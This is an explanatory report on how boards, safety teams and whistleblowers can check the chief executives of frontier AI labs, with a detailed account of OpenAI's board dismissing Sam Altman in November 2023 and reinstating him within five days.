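# Boards, Safety Teams and Whistleblowers at Frontier AI Labs When Leadership Is Distrusted

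## Who can check the head of an AI lab

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known outside China are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Training a frontier model takes more computing power than most companies can buy, so California's lawmakers used computing power to decide which developers their 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, would cover. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the law applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computational operations, with further duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

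The chief executive of a lab has the largest say in which models to train, how much computing power safety research gets, when a model goes on sale and what outsiders learn when something goes wrong. Directors and safety staff have sometimes believed that a chief executive was making these decisions dangerously or explaining them dishonestly. OpenAI has had two well-known disputes of this kind. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. In October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, who say they lost their jobs for putting safety first. OpenAI denies this.

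Chief executives have especially wide discretion over disclosure. Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) limits that discretion slightly. It requires large developers to publish their approach to managing catastrophic risk, and it requires the state to run a channel for reports of critical safety incidents. But the statute exempts those reports from public records law, so officials may know about an incident without customers or voters learning of it.

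Many people can object to an executive's decision, but few of them can overrule it. Those who can object include directors, shareholders, the lab's safety team (the employees whose job is to find, measure or reduce the risks of its models) and outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that examines models and incidents.

### The formal powers

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, a corporation's board manages the business or directs those who do. Officers, including the chief executive, have the duties that the bylaws or a board resolution give them. The statute doesn't reserve decisions about product releases for the chief executive. A board can make those decisions itself or delegate them to a committee of directors, which may exercise nearly all of the board's powers. OpenAI's Safety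 and Security Committee, which can stop a model's release, is one such committee.

The board normally appoints the chief executive and can also dismiss them. Unless the company's rules require more, a majority of directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present decides a vote. On a board of six, four directors can hold a meeting and three of them can pass a decision.

Shareholders elect the directors. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove a director with or without cause, though the Delaware Code makes exceptions. If only some of the directors are up for election each year, shareholders normally need cause to remove one. If a special class of shares elects certain directors, only that class can remove them without cause.

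Voting power at an AI lab can be separate from economic ownership. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed just before the company went public, describes a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters but no economic rights. A company owned by the seven co-founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds that share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects the majority of directors through another class of stock, so the founders' company does not control the whole board. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation holds the controlling vote and appoints the directors of the for-profit company.

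A charity has no shareholders to police its directors, so the state does. The California Government Code's *Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act* (2024) gives the state's attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charitable assets. The attorney general can sue directors for the charity's losses, recover the cost of the lawsuit from them and ask a court to remove them. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it incorporated, both supervise its nonprofit. To remove a chief executive, either would have to persuade a judge or use the threat of a lawsuit to bargain.

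### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors have a fiduciary duty of care, which means gathering the facts and weighing them properly, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting the company's interests ahead of their own. In an ordinary company, they owe both duties to the corporation and its stockholders, as the State of Delaware explains in *The Delaware Way*. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, describes the underlying bargain, in which stockholders put up the capital and take the risk, and directors manage the business on their behalf. Under the business judgment rule, judges defer to directors who have acted loyally and carefully, even when the decision turns out badly.

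An ordinary board may consider the public's interests only when doing so also benefits stockholders financially. It can hold back a dangerous product because lawsuits and lost customers would cost more than the delay, but it lacks that justification if the delay would protect the public and leave stockholders poorer.

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions require the directors of these for-profit companies to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's charter commits the company to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

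That balancing duty constrains directors only weakly. A director meets it if the decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so bad that no sensible person would back it. Owning the company's stock does not in itself count as a conflict of interest. Directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is supposed to help, so those people cannot sue. Only stockholders can sue, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. In a private company worth $500 billion, a 2% stake is worth about $10 billion.

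Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on these duties on July 29, 2026, in a case about MPower Financing, which lends to international students. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. The judge held that this requirement cannot bind directors of a public benefit corporation, who must also weigh two other interests. According to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), the plaintiffs lost because they challenged only the search for a better price and never alleged that the directors had failed to inform themselves about the other two interests. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, expect the ruling to give such boards significant protection and flexibility.

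At an AI lab, that protection gives directors good legal cover whether they delay a model at a cost to shareholders or weigh the same risks and release it.

Nonprofit directors also owe duties of care and loyalty, but to the charity and its purpose. (California calls its ordinary charities "public benefit corporations", but they are nonprofits, unrelated to the Delaware form.) The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities* tells directors to use their own judgment and not simply adopt what management recommends. It suggests keeping paid executives off the board, because the board has to oversee them and they depend on the charity for their living. The charity must not pay at least 51% of its directors for other work. If directors breach their duties, the attorney general can sue, and so can the charity itself, its members if it has any, and any single director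 or officer. The guide does not list ordinary employees among those who can sue.

### What employees stand to lose

Most of these labs have their headquarters in California, where employment is "at will" by default, meaning either side may end it at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. The law forbids retaliation, which means dismissing or otherwise punishing someone for a report that the law protects. The employer normally gives some other reason for the dismissal, which the employee may suspect is a pretext. The employer usually holds most of the records that would show the real reason.

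Employees also sign confidentiality agreements. At a lab, these can cover test results, security incidents and unreleased models, which is most of what a safety researcher would want to discuss with outsiders. Even when the lab has invited the outsider in, there can be disputes over what employees may share. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, and one of them said his managers told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information.

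Labs pay much of a researcher's compensation in equity, which the researcher earns by staying. Suppose a researcher joins with a grant of 4,000 share units that vest evenly over four years. After two years, 2,000 units have vested and belong to the researcher. A researcher who leaves or loses the job at that point normally forfeits the other 2,000.

Even vested equity in a private company is hard to sell, because it has no public market and the company's rules usually restrict private sales. Employees mostly wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which investors buy equity from staff, or for the company to list on a stock exchange. The company arranges the tender and sets its terms, including who may take part and how much each person may sell. If it excludes a former employee, that person may have no way to turn even very valuable equity into cash.

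Until an AI lab lists its shares, it has a hold over current and former staff that a listed company mostly lacks. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out US$14 billion by June 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *AI liquidity*). Anthropic then listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, raising $81.3 billion, which CBS News called a record in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). OpenAI's employees were still waiting for a listing. In August, the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told them to expect one in 2027, or sooner if growth held (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*).

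### Four ways to raise a concern

An employee who thinks a decision is dangerous can raise it with a manager, a safety committee or the board. Raising it internally does not breach the confidentiality agreement, and it reaches people who can change the decision. But unless the channel is anonymous, the employer learns who complained, and the person who receives the complaint may report to the executive it concerns.

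An employee can report a concern to a regulator, who does not work for the chief executive. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of its rules to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power over the problem, and it bars contracts that would stop them. But a regulator may lack the expertise or legal power to act before a model ships, and the employee may never hear what came of the report.

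Journalists are not on that list of recipients. An employee who goes to the press generally risks dismissal and a lawsuit for breach of confidence, and so usually asks for anonymity. But publicity puts pressure on a lab, because it reaches customers, investors, legislators and the rest of the staff at once.

Resigning in public means leaving and explaining why under one's own name. The employer can no longer fire the person, and giving up salary and unvested equity makes the complaint more credible. But the confidentiality agreement still applies after the person leaves, so the explanation tends to lack specifics. If the person has also signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, even a vague explanation may breach it. The lab also loses a critic who could see what was happening inside.

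### Three conditions for a working check

Whether a person or body can actually restrain a chief executive depends on three things, all of which arise in ordinary companies too.

First, whoever checks the head of a lab has to learn the facts without relying on that person. Delaware law does not require this, and it fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's own officers, even if an officer has misled them. Executive pay shows why relying on those reports can be inadequate. When a charity's board reviews an executive's salary, the California Department of Justice advises it to exclude the executive from the decision, from the research into what similar organisations pay, and from hiring any consultant who does that research. A chief executive who picks the comparisons can make almost any salary look average. Similarly, a lab's board that hears about a model's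 test results only from the executive who wants to release it has checked little. The board needs to hear directly from the safety team or an outside evaluator.

The second condition is authority to act. In one Delaware case, a company had agreed that its founder must approve many significant transactions in advance. Even if its directors had all the facts and voted unanimously, they would still have needed the founder's consent. The court held that putting such a term in a governance agreement broke the rule that the board manages the business. Delaware's legislature amended the law in 2024 to let companies make many such agreements with their stockholders. Safety teams usually lack the authority to act. They often know more about a model's dangers than anyone else at the lab, but they can only warn, unless the lab's rules give them a veto.

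Third, the decision has to hold up once staff, investors and business partners respond. MPower's directors had good information and full legal authority, but few options. Their loan terms required the company to hold at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025, and an attempt to raise money had failed. Two existing lenders, who already owned about a quarter of the stock, offered a rescue in return for the right to convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round. Converting could raise their stake to about 85%. The board appointed three independent directors, who hired their own lawyers and financial advisers and let other possible investors examine the company's finances. They eventually approved the lenders' deal. They could have refused it, but the company would then have had to find the cash elsewhere quickly.

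A frontier lab depends on outsiders in much the same way, for money and computing power. It also depends on a few hundred researchers whom any competitor would readily hire. If enough of these outsiders and researchers side with a chief executive whom the board has voted to remove, the company can lose the money, computing power and staff it needs to operate.

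## How OpenAI's board came to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023

In November 2023, a nonprofit with six directors controlled OpenAI. On November 16, four of them signed a document dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman, and they announced his dismissal the next day. He was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to quit.

The directors explained very little at the time, and much of the detail became public only through a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns its competitor xAI, sued in 2024. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he accused Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission, and the trial opened in a federal court in Oakland in April 2026. Musk's lawyers chose their evidence to persuade jurors that Altman was dishonest. But most of the witnesses to the dismissal were not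 Musk's allies. They testified under oath, and some discussed documents they had written in 2022 and 2023.

### The board and its powers

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. Musk pledged $1 billion in donations but, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), never came close to giving that much. He testified that he gave roughly $38 million (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit company under the nonprofit to raise money for computing power. Investors in this "capped-profit" company could earn only a fixed multiple of what they put in. The cap for the first investors was 100 times, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft became the largest investor but had no seat on the board.

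The for-profit company's operating agreement with its investors gave the nonprofit control and put the mission ahead of profit. The nonprofit's directors could therefore dismiss the chief executive without consulting investors. They could also decide when OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI.

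OpenAI had also published a Charter in 2018, a statement of principles separate from its legal founding documents. In it, OpenAI declared that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity and promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any other safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A director who took the Charter literally could put the mission ahead of OpenAI's commercial success.

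Musk's 2024 complaint, reproduced by HackerNoon (2024), lists the six directors. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

Three directors left OpenAI's board during 2023, which made it possible to dismiss Altman. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The board needed a quorum of four, so all four remaining directors, including Sutskever, had to take part if it was to act without Altman and Brockman.

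Toner's seat was in doubt that autumn. In October 2023 she published a paper that, as Sutskever remembered it, criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. He thought this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, discussed her departure with Altman and at one point supported it. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted in Willison (2023), argued that Altman wanted Toner out so that he could gain a majority and appoint sympathetic directors. Without her, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have outnumbered D'Angelo and McCauley by three to two. Gwern inferred Altman's motive from this vote count, and such a plan would have worked only if Sutskever had stayed on Altman's side.

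### How concerns reached the directors

McCauley joined the board in 2018, "cautiously optimistic" about a structure she believed could resist investor pressure. But she testified that the structure worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed, and by 2023 the directors doubted that Altman was doing so. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said in the deposition that Piedmont Exedra reported. She sorted the board's worries into "buckets": resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from OpenAI's senior leaders.

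The most important of those leaders was Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In a document dated September 30, 2022, more than a year before the dismissal, she listed her complaints about Altman's management, and she apparently gave the list to him. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes her as writing that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing chaos and staff turnover. She complained that OpenAI's top goal was to reach $100 million in revenue, and that Altman did not mind how it got there. She also asked him to bring his concerns directly to her so that she would not hear about them from others.

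Murati also shared her concerns with Sutskever. According to 97.9 WEVE, he testified at the trial that they had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Sutskever then approached Toner, who described that conversation as a starting point for the dismissal. Sutskever eventually spoke with all three outside directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots to support his claims.

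Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. He told the outside directors that he thought they should dismiss Altman. He also sent them a similar memo he had written about Brockman.

Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo relied on Murati as well as Sutskever. Toner testified that Murati's conversations with the directors were a significant factor in their decision, and that Murati and Sutskever had added materially to concerns the directors already had.

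Murati had supplied much of the evidence for dismissing Altman. However, Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports her testimony that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Her account is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's memory of long discussions about removing Altman. She may have changed her mind, or she may have wanted the directors to rein him in without dismissing him.

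### The allegations and the evidence for them

The best-known allegation concerns ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Toner testified that she learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter. She was used to the board knowing little, so this did not surprise her, and it led her to conclude that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". The quotation comes from courtroom notes by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

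Toner's evidence is from memory, but her account has been consistent. She had said the same in an interview two years earlier, as *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reported. Shivon Zilis, who was also a director when ChatGPT came out, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis is a less independent witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. The launch came a year before the dismissal, so it helps explain the directors' distrust but not why they acted when they did.

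Several witnesses accused Altman of telling colleagues different things. Murati testified that he would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and that he was sometimes deceptive with her. Sutskever said Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run, which Sutskever regarded as lying. A less suspicious colleague might have thought Altman was avoiding an argument. Murati also complained that he told people what they wanted to hear and put off controversial decisions.

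The most serious allegation involves a safety review. OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal staff body separate from the board of directors, examined new models before release. According to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, Altman told Murati that the legal department had said one new model, reportedly GPT-4 Turbo, did not need this review. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who headed that department, and found that his account differed from Altman's. Asked under oath whether Altman had told her the truth, she said no.

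This allegation has some documentary support in a section of Sutskever's memo, which includes screenshots from Murati. But Sutskever never spoke to Kwon, and in 2025 he admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had opposed one. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that Altman had released the model without a review. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that Altman and Kwon gave Murati different accounts. Murati called the difference a "misalignment" between the two men, which could mean it was a misunderstanding.

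Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee at OpenAI, testified that another model had skipped the review. She said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board evaluated it, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents before its models became more powerful. Because Microsoft deployed the model, the incident is weaker evidence about Altman's honesty than about how easily a model could bypass the review.

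Altman's financial interests also raised questions. Field lists his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund among the subjects on which he allegedly lied to the directors or left things out. Zilis worried about a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear energy company in which both Altman and Brockman had invested. She thought it strange for OpenAI to bet so heavily on a company with no product yet.

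Some of the memo was hearsay. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap, and he did not check with Lightcap. He also wrote, again on Murati's word, that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman, and he did not ask Brockman about it.

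All this makes the memo weaker evidence than its length suggests. Sutskever himself said that "most or all" of its screenshots came from Murati, so the directors were mostly reading evidence that she had supplied and he had arranged. The screenshots could show what people had written to each other, but someone still had to ask Kwon and the others what had happened. Sutskever suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain colleagues, including the research executive Bob McGrew, but he did not know whether they did. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

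### Altman's answer and the WilmerHale review

Altman testified on May 12, 2026. Molo began his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied, "I believe so." When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman said he had heard people say that. He rejected testimony that he was dishonest and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Newsday (2026). Newsday and Bloomberg report only this general denial, and no answer from him about the ChatGPT launch or the review of GPT-4 Turbo.

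When discussing Musk, Altman said the founders started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions. According to Altman, Musk demanded complete control of a proposed for-profit company in 2017 and suggested that it might pass to his children after his death. The directors who dismissed Altman could have applied the same argument against one-person control to him.

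The only formal investigation of the dismissal took place after Altman had returned. Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw it. They interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale, as OpenAI (2023) announced in December 2023. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the former board.

OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman. It concluded that the directors' public statement had accurately described their decision and reasons, and that they had acted within their broad discretion. But it found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The board then expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman and reappointed Altman as a director.

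The former directors could cite WilmerHale's finding of no hidden motive, and Altman could cite its finding that his conduct did not require them to dismiss him. But that second finding does not settle whether he misled them. A board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts, even if it cannot prove a particular lie.

OpenAI released only the summary of the investigation report (OODA Loop, 2024). The summary contains no account of the ChatGPT launch, the GPT-4 Turbo review or any other incident, and no judgement on whether Altman told the truth about them. The public therefore learned that trust had broken down, but not whether the directors had good reason to distrust Altman. Zilis testified that this troubled her most about the aftermath, because she thought the investigators had not shared what really happened. Much of the underlying evidence became public only two years later,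 through Musk's lawsuit.

### How far safety drove the decision

Toner said the directors dismissed Altman over a pattern of behaviour rather than a single cause, and she described that pattern in terms of honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Many outsiders assumed in 2023 that the directors thought OpenAI's technology was becoming dangerous, but WilmerHale concluded that they had not acted out of worry about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, how fast it was developing them, or its finances. Murati likewise testified that her own concerns were "completely management related".

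But the directors' job was to oversee a company that they believed was building a dangerous technology, and they could not do this with unreliable information. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test whether one is safe. If so, directors have to rely on the judgement and honesty of the people who build the models. McCauley said the board had growing doubts about its oversight at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever told the jury that Altman's conduct did not help OpenAI towards "any grand goal", and he counted building safe AGI among those goals.

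David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, addressed the GPT-4 Turbo allegation as an expert on nonprofit governance. Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour, and Molo asked him to assume that Musk's lawyers had described the facts correctly. On that assumption, Schizer said, a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely telling others that it didn't need one, even if the model turned out to be safe. That standard is reasonable, because directors who have been misled about a harmless release have cause to doubt what the chief executive tells them about a dangerous one.

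WilmerHale's conclusion and the directors' testimony are therefore compatible. The directors lost trust in Altman mostly over his candour and management, and the risks of AI made them less willing to tolerate a chief executive they did not trust. They might well have dismissed the head of an ordinary software company on the same evidence, but they would have had less reason to hurry. None of the main witnesses said the directors dismissed Altman because they considered a particular model too dangerous.

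### The vote and the announcement

The directors kept their plans from Altman because they expected him to defeat them. Sutskever sent his memo only to the three outside directors, in a self-deleting email because he was afraid it would leak. He said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Brockman, the board's chairman, did not know what the others were planning, according to Fortune (2024). Sutskever and the three outside directors could not meet unless all four were present, so Altman could have stopped the vote by winning over any one of them.

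Secrecy also kept the directors from testing their case, because if they questioned many of Altman's colleagues, one of them might tell him. WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, without warning key stakeholders and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever agreed that the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had been considering Altman's removal for a year but had thought little about how the staff would react, and expected them not to "feel strongly either way". WilmerHale found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease OpenAI's internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

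On November 16, Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed the document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive. They also removed Altman and Brockman from the board.

In their public statement on November 17, the directors wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, "hindering" the board's "ability to exercise its responsibilities" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). They added that they no longer had confidence in his ability to lead OpenAI. They gave no example of what he had concealed or misstated, and did not mention the memo or the complaints from senior staff. They also did not say whether safety was involved, so employees, investors and journalists had to guess, and some speculated about a secret and alarming technical discovery.

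A fuller statement could have exposed Murati and invited a lawsuit from Altman, and the directors had not checked some of the allegations well enough to publish them. But they had accused a popular chief executive of dishonesty without giving his staff any way to judge whether it was true. Brockman resigned in protest. Two days after the announcement, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, could still offer his colleagues only Microsoft's "best understanding" of what had happened, starting with Sutskever, in an email that Internal Tech Emails published.

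Murati, the new interim chief executive, could have told the staff more about the dismissal than almost anyone. But Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to it.

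## Why the dismissal was reversed within five days

On the evening of Thursday, November 16, the directors told Murati that she would be running OpenAI the next day. On Friday she phoned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott with the news, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. In an email that weekend, Scott wrote that she sounded "like she had been run over by a truck". The email is among more than 200 court documents that the technology site GeekWire used to reconstruct the crisis. Musk's lawyers selected the documents partly to show Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, but the emails and texts were written that weekend, so they don't depend on anyone's memory.

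### From Friday to Tuesday

At noon Pacific time on Friday, the directors told Altman of his dismissal and published their statement. OpenAI held a staff meeting at 2 p.m. By that night, Brockman, Jakub Pachocki (the head of research) and a handful of other researchers had resigned. Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors were hearing reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup".

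On Saturday, Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., where these people could work. Within hours it had done the legal work and had the papers ready to file on Monday morning. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote that Microsoft could "support Sam in whatever way is needed".

That weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders had left OpenAI a few years earlier. Sutskever said in his deposition that he didn't know which company had approached the other first. He remembered a call on which Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, another Anthropic leader, expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles, which soon ended the talks. The directors also discussed making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI, according to courtroom notes by Elizabeth Lopatto of The Verge. Toner called this "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".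 Sutskever was very unhappy about the proposed merger and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter. The merger would probably have needed Microsoft's consent, because the 2019 investment agreement gave Microsoft an effective veto over mergers.

The directors were negotiating with Altman at the same time. D'Angelo was looking for a new board that both sides could accept, and Altman complained that the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". Murati had even rehired him, according to text messages that Field describes. On Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, whom she described to Altman as "rando twitch guy". They also issued a second statement, standing by the dismissal and blaming Altman's "lack of transparency". Murati told Nadella she would not sign it.

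That night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft, as Fortune (2023) reported.

The staff letter followed on Monday. An early version had 505 signatures, according to Tech Monitor. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed by the end of the day. The total later passed 750. The signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". They said they might leave for Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs, unless the whole board resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. They also objected to the replacement of Murati, who was the first to sign. According to Mobile World Live, they wanted software executive Bret Taylor and former congressman Will Hurd as new independent directors.

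Sutskever also signed the employees' letter. SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis. Here's what you need to know* quotes his statement about the board's actions, in which he wrote, "I deeply regret my participation." Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still outnumbered him on the board, and they held out until Tuesday.

### The settlement

On Tuesday, Altman texted Microsoft's executives about possible directors. In the messages, which GeekWire published with most of the names restored, Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella opposed both Greene and Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist who had spent 14 years on Amazon's board. He admitted in court that he objected because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, but said Altman had started the discussion and the directors were free to ignore his advice. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people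 Nadella suggested came from a safety background, Nadella answered that he hadn't thought safety was the problem.

OpenAI announced the deal late that night. Altman returned as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman regained his board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. The new board would investigate the dismissal.

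Altman did not get everything he wanted. Smith warned him that his future would depend on Summers, whom Smith thought too "mercurial". Altman replied, "it's bullshit but i want to save this".

The departing directors had reason to worry about who would run the investigation. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had previously proposed him for the board. She recalled Taylor mentioning his long connection with Altman. Heath excerpts her deposition in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. Hurd, the other person the staff had asked for, also had a link to Altman. Toner testified that Altman had once wanted to donate several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd's election campaign while expecting Hurd to rejoin the board. Altman dropped the idea after Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected.

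### Why the directors gave way

The directors' silence about their reasons hurt them most with people who had not yet taken sides. Nadella agreed in court that a lack of candour would be grounds for firing a chief executive. But he said that whenever he asked the directors why they had fired Altman, they "never gave me a specific answer", according to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI was ‘amateur city’*. He testified that he had wondered whether "jealousies" were involved, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

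If the directors had given one verified example, such as the conflicting accounts of the GPT-4 Turbo safety review, Nadella would have found it harder to support Altman without asking him about it. Staff could have debated Altman's conduct as well as the board's. The decision might still have been reversed, because Microsoft had $13 billion invested in OpenAI regardless of what Altman had done, and his closest colleagues resigned within hours.

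Murati already knew the board's reasons for dismissing Altman, but they didn't persuade her to defend the decision. She had supplied much of the directors' evidence, and on the Sunday night she texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". In her testimony, however, she said the board "wasn't transparent" about the dismissal.

Murati's public support would probably have made the biggest difference on the first day. According to Toner, Murati told the directors she would serve as interim chief executive only if they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati could do that herself, but said she was waiting to see how the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The criticism is fair, but it also suits Toner, whose board had given Murati less than a day's notice and evidently hadn't made sure of her support. If Murati had told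 Friday's staff meeting about her own complaints, employees would have heard the case against Altman from an executive they worked with. The directors would also have had less reason to replace her, which would have given the staff one fewer grievance.

When Sutskever changed sides, the other directors lost the support of the only remaining board member who worked at OpenAI. He said he switched because he feared the company "would be destroyed", and he told the jury that reinstating Altman was "a Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt. He did not say that he had changed his mind about Altman's honesty.

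#### The tender offer

Employees were also weeks away from a large payout. Investors led by Thrive Capital had offered to buy their equity at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its April valuation of $28 billion, according to HRKatha. Fortune's *A breakdown of the OpenAI “boardroom coup” that ousted CEO Sam Altman* (2023) reported that the offer was set to end at the beginning of December. The investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, according to The Information. Split equally among 770 employees, $1 billion would have been about $1.3 million each, but the real amounts would have varied widely, and some of the sellers would have been former employees or earlier investors.

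Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the sale was in doubt by Saturday. Three former employees who had planned to sell expected either no sale or a lower price, according to a summary in The Loadstar. The sale went ahead after Altman returned, and employees had until January 5, 2024 to take part.

Even without the tender offer, staff would have owned equity that a collapse could make worthless, but they would have had less reason to want the dispute settled that week. Money is a weaker explanation for their threat to leave, because a mass departure would have ruined the company whose shares they hoped to sell. The threat made financial sense only if they expected the directors to give in or Microsoft to compensate them.

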